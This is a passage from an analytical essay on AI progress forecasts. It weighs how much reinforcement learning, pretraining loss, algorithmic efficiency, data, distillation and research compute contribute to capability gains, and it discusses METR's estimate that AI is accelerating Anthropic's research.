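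These gains were cheap while reinforcement learning was a small part of training. If it costs 1 per cent as much as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises the total cost of training by about 9 per cent. Once it costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. An xAI chart from July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had already reached this point. Ord expected perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase at the other companies. After that, longer reasoning would be the main way left to turn compute into capability, and users would have to pay for it with every question.

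An important reply is that companies can train the results of long reasoning back into their models. A model uses, say, 50,000 tokens to work on each problem, and a program keeps the solutions that pass a check. The company then trains the next model to reach the same answers in fewer tokens. That model can use the saved tokens to attempt harder problems, and its solutions become new training material. DeepMind used a similar cycle to train AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing program. The program searched many moves ahead, and training taught its neural network to pick the moves that the search found.

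Some of Ord's own figures support this reply. He found that o3 needed about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to get the same scores on tests of programming and science. OpenAI had therefore made some of what once required long reasoning possible with shorter answers. If a company spends $6 billion a year on running a model, cutting the tokens per task to a third saves $4 billion, which would pay for a lot of extra training.

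Later models that do not reason at length also improved. On Epoch AI's index, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct scored 145 in September 2025, compared with 142 for o1 nine months earlier. The Qwen score has a wide uncertainty range, from 139 to 152. Better pretraining may account for part of the gain.

Other companies have copied reasoning with very little compute. Microsoft first trained Phi-4-reasoning on worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini, and Nvidia used solutions from R1 for one of its Llama-Nemotron models. Both models scored well with little reinforcement learning. They are limited evidence for the reply to Ord, because each learned from a strong reasoning model that already existed. The reply requires a company to keep repeating the cycle with its own best model, which works only if the company can check the new solutions. Solutions are much easier to check in mathematics and programming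 than in business strategy or historical research.

### The 2025 forecasts against the models of 2026

Epoch AI was right that reinforcement learning compute could not keep growing tenfold every few months. Six tenfold increases from R1's level in two years would have led to runs of 6 × 10^29 FLOP, about 2,000 times the estimated training compute of GPT-4.5. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP in total, including reinforcement learning. Even if reinforcement learning had used all of it, that would be no more than about 170 times R1's reinforcement learning compute.

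Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5. Progress in that period must therefore have come mostly from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and other improvements made after pretraining. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI gained 11.5 points in the seven months from o1-preview to o3, or almost 20 a year, and 5.3 points in the eight months from o3 to GPT-5.2, or about 8 a year.

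That looks like the slowdown Epoch AI and Ord expected. The evidence is only suggestive, because the scores are imprecise. If GPT-5.2's true score were at the top of its range, OpenAI would have gained about 15 points per year after o3. The early rate also includes the step from an unfinished preview to a full model, which no company can repeat indefinitely.

Yet overall progress did not slow down in 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 on Anthropic's index in November, 27 points more than o3 had scored 19 months earlier, a gain of about 17 points a year. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 reached 179.4, although 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested its own models with their best internal settings and OpenAI's with public ones.

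OpenAI's pretraining began to improve faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the company's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) regards the data as evidence that pretraining has not plateaued. SemiAnalysis had reported that OpenAI had fixed its problems with pretraining and expected faster progress as a result.

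Ord suspects that the change in OpenAI's loss may be partly an artefact of measurement. OpenAI measured it on a small amount of its own code, and critics have pointed out that newer models train on more code than older ones. But Ivanov's similar results for code and web text make this explanation less likely. Anthropic's loss also fell, from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.237 for Fable 5.2. At least part of the improvement in pretraining is probably real.

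However, the same fall in loss has not always brought the same gain in score. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by ten points. Between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.141, which would have added about 50 points at the earlier rate. The total gain was only 27, even with two more years' work on reinforcement learning methods since o1. One possible reason is that better pretraining and reinforcement learning partly teach the same skills, so their gains overlap.

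Ord's forecast was therefore wrong about the overall pace of progress. The loss fell quickly again, although at Anthropic this did not require training runs much larger than those of 2024. If better methods lowered the loss, Ord may still be right that adding compute to pretraining and reinforcement learning had become less productive. His mistake would then have been to expect progress to slow because compute was growing more slowly.

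Researchers also still disagree about how much more reinforcement learning can achieve. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training to turn them into superhuman AI researchers. This is a judgement, and they say it is unclear how much such progress depends on better pretraining. Ivanov's estimate gives their view some support over a shorter period, because open-weight models with the same loss kept improving into mid-2026.

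### Planned chips and longer reasoning

New data centres affect what users can do more directly through longer reasoning than through training. A company can use extra chips to let an existing model work longer the same day, whereas using them for training means choosing a run, carrying it out and hoping that the old trends continue.

Epoch AI estimates that the capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before. On a logarithmic scale, raw compute accounts for a little over 60 per cent of the growth in agent capacity. If both rates continued for two years, agent capacity would grow 21-fold and raw compute about sevenfold.

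If the trend in the o1 chart held, 21 times as much reasoning per question would raise a score from 20 to about 60 per cent. But companies will use much of the new capacity to serve more people and take on more tasks. If the number of tasks tripled each year, each task would get only about 2.4 times as much reasoning after two years, which would add about 11 percentage points. The real effect could be quite different, since the chart covers one mathematics competition and one early model.

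Planned compute hardly limits work on a single important problem. A company with millions of chips can already give one research question thousands of times as much inference compute as an ordinary request gets. Whether that produces an answer depends on how well the model uses the extra compute and whether anyone can check the result.

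## How much progress comes from better algorithms

Teaching models to reason was an unusually large improvement in method. Most improvements are smaller, such as cleaner training text or a design that uses only some of the parameters for each token. Researchers estimate their combined effect by measuring algorithmic efficiency, which means comparing how much compute it took to train equally capable models from different years.

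Older and newer models rarely have exactly the same score, so researchers often have to estimate how much compute the older methods would have needed to match the newer model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 had several years earlier, but does much better on the knowledge test MMLU. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* uses the scores of other GPT models to convert that difference into compute, and gets an efficiency gain of two to five times a year. The gain includes better training data as well as better algorithms, so Epoch AI prefers to call it software progress.

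### The main estimates

The best-known estimate covers pretraining from 2012 to 2023. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* fitted a scaling law to the loss, date and training compute of 231 models, with a given amount of compute becoming more effective by a constant factor each year. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, so efficiency rose 2.8-fold a year. Compute still contributed more to progress than algorithms did, and its share grew over time, according to MIT CSAIL's *From recurrent networks to GPT-4*. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-led the study, thought that algorithms had improved steadily while companies increased compute faster and faster.

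The fitted law assumes that every company has equally good methods at any given time, which is clearly false. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this error could make the estimate much too high or too low, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published figure.

Two other estimates are close to threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical review from February 2026, lists Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold and a figure of about threefold from Gundlach and colleagues. The agreement is partly luck, because Amodei was only guessing and Gundlach and colleagues based their figure on falling prices.

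The December 2025 estimate of sixfold a year uses capability scores instead of loss, so it can include gains from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI assumed that:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of a model's methods and data. Epoch AI averaged k across the three Llama families described earlier and got 0.168. It then calculated b for the best models of each period and found that b rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same rise from compute alone, a company would have to multiply its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9, each year.

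The result depends heavily on the slope. If extra compute adds little capability, better methods must explain more of the progress that actually happened.

| Models used for the slope | Capability added by ten times the compute | Efficiency gain per year | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.41 | 5-fold | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.46 | 4-fold | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.28 | 20-fold | 7 to 50 |

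Epoch AI is suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but could not find a reason to exclude it. So the data are compatible with anything from almost no efficiency gain each year to a 50-fold gain.

An analysis on LessWrong reached a still higher figure for 2023 to 2025. Its author took capability scores from a commercial index that averages ten benchmarks. For each of about a dozen score levels, he drew a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The slope of each line gives the yearly fall in the compute needed for that score. The weighted average was 57-fold a year, usually rounded to 60, and the median was 16-fold.

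These lines are based on very few models. One line implied a 30,000-fold gain per year from less than eight months of data, while another implied only a twofold gain. A critic suspected that the result came mainly from two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had probably used far more compute than necessary. Without them, the average fell to 44-fold, but the median stayed at 16-fold. The critic still thought the method unreliable, but he expected the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model to fall about 13-fold in the following year. The author's own forecast was similar, at 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance of between 2-fold and 200-fold.

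Epoch AI found estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year in the studies it reviewed. Its best guess is tenfold, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50. I put little weight on the difference between sixfold and tenfold.

### Catching up and moving ahead

The 60-fold figure measures how quickly it gets cheaper to reproduce a capability that some model already has. Forecasting how good the best models will be in 2028 requires estimating how much a company could improve its best model each year if its compute stayed the same.

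Suppose a leading company reaches a new level with 10^26 FLOP, and a year later a rival reaches it with 2 × 10^24. The rival needed 50 times less compute, but the leader's methods may have improved much less than that. The rival knew the level was reachable, and it could choose training data to suit the benchmarks that people use for comparisons. It could also train on text written by the leader's model, whereas the first company to reach a level has no model at that level to copy.

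Algorithmic progress is harder to measure at the frontier. To measure how much methods improved between 2024 and 2026, researchers would need to know how good a model the 2024 methods could have produced with 2026 compute. Companies rarely spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model with outdated methods, so researchers extrapolate from smaller models.

In Epoch AI's December 2025 data, efficiency rose about sixfold a year among the most capable models of each period, and about ninefold among the models with the best methods for their compute, whether or not they were the most capable. The sixfold figure is better for estimating how much progress at the frontier comes from better algorithms.

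### Data and distillation

If algorithms became ten times more efficient every year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Epoch AI finds this hard to believe because the two models have fairly similar designs, and suspects that better data account for much of the gain.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested this with small models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public collection of text. They then trained models using different combinations of the two, so a 2019 recipe could be used with 2025 text, or a 2025 recipe with 2019 text. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because loss is not comparable between models trained on different text.

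With 10^19 FLOP, six years of better data helped as much as 12 times the compute, and six years of better recipes helped as much as 3.7 times the compute. The two gains were largely independent, so together they come to about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Data supplied about two thirds of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale. GPT-2 learned mostly from about 9 billion tokens of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, researchers could draw on the whole web and train a separate program to pick out the pages that help a model most.

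A 44-fold gain over six years is far smaller than the 47,000-fold gain that sixfold annual growth would produce. The gap could arise because Patel and Han used only public methods, left out reinforcement learning, and trained with about ten million times less compute than a frontier model, when some innovations help only at large scale. Data quality may also matter less in large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. The experiment is good evidence that data account for much of the gain in small models, but weak evidence about the total gain at the frontier.

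Distillation distorts the comparison in another way. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of the larger model BERT and took only 3 per cent as much compute to train. But its developers needed BERT first, so producing it took slightly more compute in total than producing BERT alone. Comparing only the two training runs would miss this and show a gain of more than thirtyfold. Epoch AI dropped distilled models from its December 2025 estimate for this reason. Outsiders cannot always identify distilled models, because companies seldom disclose how they produced their training data.

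### Dividing the credit

If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows twelvefold. On a logarithmic scale, training compute accounts for log 4 / log 12, or about 56 per cent, of that growth. If efficiency grows sixfold instead, effective compute grows 24-fold and training compute's share falls to 44 per cent.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute's share if training compute grows 4-fold | Compute's share if training compute doubles |
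|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 67% | 50% |
| 3-fold | 56% | 39% |
| 6-fold | 44% | 28% |
| 10-fold | 38% | 23% |

The share of progress that comes from better algorithms depends as much on growth in compute as on the efficiency estimate. The largest known or estimated training runs stayed near 3 × 10^26 FLOP between GPT-4.5 and Fable 5.0. If those estimates are right, larger runs contributed almost nothing to progress at the frontier in that period, whatever the rate of efficiency gains. If companies return to fourfold growth by 2028, compute could again account for close to half of progress.

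This arithmetic treats compute and methods as separate, but the value of each can depend on the other. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, using better methods. Its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so the company reports an efficiency gain of about 3.3-fold. But with only 10^25 FLOP, the new methods would have matched a model trained with 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP using the 2025 methods, so the gain at the old scale is only 2.5-fold.

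Effective compute rises tenfold in this example, but the split of credit between compute and methods depends on which changes first. If the company triples its compute and then changes its methods, compute contributes a factor of 3 and methods a factor of 3.3, so compute gets 48 per cent of the credit. If it changes its methods first, they contribute a factor of 2.5 and the extra compute a factor of 4, so compute gets 60 per cent. Neither order is more correct. Davidson suspects that rumours of tenfold yearly gains at AI companies come from the first kind of calculation, which gives methods the larger share.

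The division also ignores the inference compute behind a reasoning model's longer answers and the research compute that went into discovering better methods.

Most estimates also miss some of the progress made after pretraining. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that improvements increasingly come from this stage, although more compute for pretraining still helps. Companies publish so little about how much compute they use for reinforcement learning that nobody has a reliable estimate of how its efficiency is changing.

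### OpenAI's loss curve

The losses Pachocki published show pretraining more directly. They cover 13 models, all tested on the same code, which OpenAI had kept out of training. Publishing them gave competitors a clearer idea of OpenAI's position, but he considered shared safety measures more urgent.

In the two-line fit by Cotra and Denain, loss fell by 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2 per cent a year before the change and 17 per cent a year afterwards. The fit leaves out an unreleased OpenAI model. METR has since put the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report.

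Larger training runs could explain part of the change. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding better methods. Once the company fixed its pretraining problems, it could apply all of those methods and use its spare compute for several larger runs within months. Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If this account is right, the steep line shows OpenAI clearing a backlog, which it cannot do every year. Between GPT-4o in May 2024 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, loss fell by an average of about 0.057 a year, which is more than twice the earlier rate but far less than seven times it.

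More compute alone probably doesn't explain the fall in loss from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-4.5 took at least five times as much training compute as GPT-4o, and its loss was 0.028 lower. The fall from GPT-4o to Astra was about five times as large. If each fivefold increase in compute lowers loss by 0.028, OpenAI would have needed roughly 3,000 times GPT-4o's compute to achieve this through compute alone. That is more than 10^29 FLOP by the higher estimates of GPT-4o's compute, which is more than all of OpenAI's chips could have done in a year. If GPT-4.5's training run was badly executed, which gw's account makes plausible, this calculation underestimates how much compute lowers loss. Even then, better methods or data probably account for much of the fall.

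It is hard to tell from a loss curve whether a model improved because of better algorithms or better data. A new model design might improve predictions on all text, while training data with more code would mainly help on code. Either change would lower OpenAI's figure, but the extra code would do less than the new design for the model's knowledge of medicine or history.

Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts that it is possible, because the test used little text. A small sample makes each model's measured loss less certain. But all 13 models had to predict the same code, so an unusually easy sample would not by itself create a sudden bend.

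OpenAI's switch to a larger vocabulary of tokens with GPT-4o could have more effect. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. With a larger vocabulary, each token usually covers more text and is harder to predict, so loss per token goes up even if the model is no worse. If the chart does not correct for the switch, it would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and make the early trend look too flat. That would exaggerate the acceleration, but it could not cause the fall in 2026.

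OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing a few more numbers.

| Possible cause | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Larger runs | The training compute of each of the 13 models |
| Better algorithms | The loss of the 2026 methods with 2024 data and 2024 amounts of compute |
| Better data | The loss of one method trained on the 2024 data and on the 2026 data |
| Measurement artefact | Loss per character on larger samples, including prose and other organisations' code |

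Davidson asks AI companies for similar figures. Running the newest methods at the scale of last year's largest run would take relatively little compute, because that run is usually smaller than this year's.

According to Techkoll, neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index bends upwards in early 2026, although one might expect a bend if pretraining suddenly improved. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use extra output tokens. OpenAI's models may have improved mainly in this way while their loss was flat, and mainly in pretraining since then. This would also fit the nearly equal losses of GPT-4o and o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's higher capability score to reinforcement learning. METR published its researchers' idea as a preliminary note, and nobody has tested it yet.

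### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic's losses, which Kaplan published in reply, also seem to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than at OpenAI. METR thinks this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's had been fairly flat. That supports gw's explanation, since a company without a long delay in pretraining would have a smaller backlog to clear.

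The test loss of Anthropic's models fell by 0.042, or 15 per cent, between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5.2. OpenAI's fell by 16 per cent between o3 and GPT-6.2 Astra, over roughly the same period. The companies tested their models on different text, so the sizes of the two falls are not directly comparable. Their similarity could be a coincidence, because nobody outside the companies knows how much loss a perfect model would still have on either text.

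Anthropic's figures are more informative about algorithms because Kaplan also gave a limit on compute. His limit of 10^26 FLOP for most of the 2026 models is only about five times what the original GPT-4 used. For those models, his statement that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains is easy to believe.

The capability trend gives a rough check. Since September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's public index has risen by about 14 points a year. Ten times the compute adds about nine points if methods don't change, so effective compute must have grown about 36-fold a year. If training compute grew fourfold a year, efficiency rose ninefold and compute accounted for about 39 per cent of the rise in the score. If the largest runs hardly grew, as the available estimates suggest, nearly all of the growth in effective compute came from better methods and data.

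Effective compute could have grown between about 20-fold and 150-fold, depending on which Llama family is used to estimate the slope. None of the Llama models reasons at length, so some of this apparent efficiency comes from extra inference compute. But even at 20-fold, training compute would have had to grow about 4.5-fold a year to account for half of the gain, and there is little sign that it did.

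Methods may not keep improving at this rate until 2028. The gains since 2024 include those from the first large-scale use of reinforcement learning, which can happen only once. However, Lorica reports that Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms, perhaps as early as 2027, with AI systems contributing to the discoveries. A forecaster who knew the size of every training run in 2028 would still have to estimate whether efficiency will improve perhaps threefold or tenfold a year. Over two years, the same chips would provide 9 times as much effective compute at the lower rate and 100 times as much at the higher rate.

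## Whether algorithmic progress itself depends on compute

People who credit compute with most AI progress can reasonably argue that better algorithms also depend on it, because researchers find them by running experiments, and experiments need chips. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for work other than the final training of the models it released. If research compute determines how fast algorithms improve, planned data centres also determine much of the progress attributed to algorithms in the previous section.

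### A model in which chips drive both

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, express this idea in two equations. One makes METR's time horizon, Y, depend on effective compute, which is algorithmic efficiency A multiplied by training compute C:

Y = F(AC)

The other describes how research compute, E, improves algorithms:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

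Here dA/dt is how fast A is rising, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ sets how much extra research compute helps, and β sets how much harder it becomes to find new ideas once researchers have found the easy ones. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency:

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

Suppose a company expands its research compute at a steady rate. If E^λ grows faster than A^β, the fraction rises and efficiency improves faster, which makes A^β grow faster too. If A^β grows faster, the fraction falls and progress slows. The growth rate therefore settles where the two grow equally fast:

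growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

These are continuous growth rates, so fourfold growth in a year is a rate of ln 4, or about 1.39. The paper cites an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. If research compute were the only input and grew fourfold a year, efficiency would grow by a factor of 4^0.95, or about 3.7, a year. That is close to several estimates in the previous section.

If training compute and research compute also grow at the same rate, the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that rate. Halving the growth rate of compute would halve that of time horizons, because it would slow both the growth of training runs and algorithmic progress.

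Whitfill and his co-authors tested part of this on two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose models differ in compute but hardly in method. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation in time horizons within the groups they compared, and 95 per cent after they adjusted for models trained on too much or too little text for their size. At this slope, ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long. The test supports the equation for time horizons, at least for these models, but it did not examine the more controversial part, whether research compute produces better algorithms.

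The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and then slows. Models would then reach a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay would be seven years. Allowing for the flattening of the line for the largest models increases the delay in reaching a one-week horizon at 50 per cent reliability from two years to seven.

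Most of this delay falls after December 2028. The model would predict a slowdown before then only if compute growth fell sooner than OpenAI projected. In the paper's data, OpenAI's compute and its models' time horizons grew at nearly the same rate. If that pattern held and a company's research and training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have recently done, its models' time horizons would grow about sixfold in two years. Under the old trend of doubling every seven months, they would grow about elevenfold.

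The forecast assumes that time horizons grew steadily from 2019 to 2025. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* finds that they have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. On a logarithmic scale, their growth rate roughly doubled, while the growth rate of compute did not. The rise of reasoning models is the most likely cause. A formula fitted to past compute could not have predicted this acceleration, although the post forecast that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

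The model also leaves out researchers. In an appendix, the team replaces research compute with a mixture of compute and labour, and the growth of efficiency becomes:

growth rate of A = 0.95 × (0.33 × growth rate of compute + 0.67 × growth rate of labour)

Labour has the larger weight, but OpenAI's staff grew only 1.6-fold a year, so compute still supplied most of the growth. By the paper's estimate, halving compute growth would reduce time-horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50.

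That conclusion holds only if research labour grows slowly. If compute growth fell from fourfold to twofold a year, research labour would have to grow almost sevenfold a year to keep time horizons on their old path. No company can hire and train people that fast, but AI systems might be able to supply the labour.

### Algorithms that work only at scale

Compute may also limit algorithmic progress because some methods help only in large training runs. The best-known estimate is that pretraining efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year, which implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) investigates which inventions produced that gain.

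Researchers trained small models and changed one component at a time, such as the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) or how the model represents word order. Most changes improved efficiency less than twofold, and the gains overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains suggested a 21.7-fold improvement over the models of the early 2010s, but a model with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding published estimates for untested inventions still left the total below 100-fold.

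The missing gains appeared in comparisons between models of different sizes. Before 2017, most language models were LSTMs, which process text one token at a time and carry forward a compressed memory of it. Transformers, the design behind today's models, can access any earlier token directly. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The Transformer's loss falls more steeply as compute grows, so its advantage widens.

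Gundlach and his colleagues extended these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023:

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers | 352-fold |
| From the 2020 rule for choosing model size to the Chinchilla law | 3.7-fold |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The Transformer and the Chinchilla law account for 88 per cent of the total on a logarithmic scale, and both help more in larger training runs. The team estimates that about a decade of algorithmic progress may have brought only a 20-fold gain at 10^16 FLOP, compared with a 32-fold gain from ten years of hardware improvements.

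This makes the rate of algorithmic progress depend on the method chosen for comparison. Imagine a company that trains a larger sparse Transformer every year but invents nothing. Compared with an LSTM, its efficiency appears to improve by about 63 per cent a year, because the Transformer's lead grows with each larger run. Its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold, so that comparison shows no improvement.

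Scale dependence also makes good ideas harder to find. A method that is slightly worse in a small experiment could be much better in a large one, and a company that runs only small experiments would discard it. More research compute lets companies test ideas closer to full scale.

The extrapolation is very long, however. The largest Transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and the curves were fitted to runs from about 10^16 FLOP upwards, far below the scale of the table. The 352-fold gain is sensitive to the slope for LSTMs, which nobody has studied as carefully as Transformers. The experiments also leave out reinforcement learning and everything discovered after 2023. I find the qualitative result convincing for the switch to Transformers, but it is weak evidence that recent inventions depend on scale to the same extent.

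Progress also continued from GPT-4.5 to Fable 5.0 although the largest training runs hardly grew, which suggests that companies can keep finding gains without much larger runs. Research compute probably grew rapidly over the same period, so this is consistent with the idea that experiments set the pace of progress.

Davidson asks what scale dependence implies for a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without additional chips. Many models of this process depend on a ratio, r:

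r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If r is above 1, each improvement in AI researchers leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI researchers improve, and progress fades. Past estimates of r may be too high for a software explosion, during which compute would hardly grow. Those estimates come from a period when training runs were growing, which increased the benefit of methods that companies had already found.

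Davidson accepts this objection but thinks the correction is small. In his invented example from the previous section, holding compute fixed cuts the measured yearly gain from 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold, which would lower r by about a quarter. He expects companies to compare methods every few months rather than yearly. If training compute triples in a year, it grows only about 1.3-fold in three months, so the growth in run size inflates the result less. These comparisons also exclude the growing advantage of an old invention such as the Transformer, because both the new and the old methods include it.

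This is reasonable if companies measure progress that way, but Davidson is guessing that they do. It does not justify estimates that compare methods from a decade apart. For a two-year forecast, the correction matters mainly for predicting what would happen with no new chips, because companies that do get larger data centres will benefit from scale-dependent methods as usual.

### Inside Anthropic

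The most detailed public evidence on AI-assisted research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, spent 11 weeks at the company from August to October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and use of AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the team did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

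METR measured progress on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and that a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising.

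The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including the latest internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. He writes that with public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump when it introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, and otherwise kept to its old pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace also fits well. If so, a larger model would explain part of what looks like faster research.

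Anthropic's figures were similar to METR's. In August the company told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report. In that version, Anthropic judged its central estimate more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

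METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic was allowed to remove any non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. The redacted material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and its analysis of bottlenecks. METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations. A public benchmark series supports the estimate of speed, but the explanation rests mostly on METR's judgement.

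### Research compute as an alternative explanation

METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but research compute could still have contributed. Tadepalli examines this with a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Each input has diminishing returns when the other stays fixed.

| Change in inputs | Effect on the pace of progress |
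|---|---|
| 4 times the labour | 4^0.55, or 2.1 times |
| 4 times the research compute | 4^0.45, or 1.9 times |
| 4 times both | 4 times |
| 3.5 times the labour | 2 times |
| 2 times both | 2 times |

If AI makes researchers twice as productive, Anthropic has good reason to give them twice as many chips, and progress then doubles. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55 per cent of that doubling and compute for 45 per cent. METR attributes 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. Split in the same proportions, that is 44 per cent of the acceleration from AI's contribution to labour and 36 per cent from research compute.

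Some of METR's interviews fit this account. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, quotes one researcher as being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Another researcher described trying many more experiments at once. METR also expected no serious shortage of compute for experiments over the next year, which would make sense if Anthropic could keep adding chips.

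The calculation assumes that additional chips cost no more than the first ones, but Anthropic has to buy them in a tight market or take them from customers and training runs. According to Barlark, Tadepalli accepts that this assumption is probably false. But he finds that the cost of extra compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling before AI could be credited with the full 80 per cent.

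I think a bigger problem is that research compute was almost certainly growing fast before October 2025 too. Progress was fairly steady then, presumably because the extra compute only made up for ideas getting harder to find. Research compute would have had to grow well above its earlier trend to double the pace. Josh You describes fast growth since 2023 in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, but his figure is an average and could hide a recent surge. Anthropic may also have moved chips from other uses to research, although customer demand for them was growing in 2026. Tadepalli's explanation is plausible but unproven without figures for research compute before and after October 2025.

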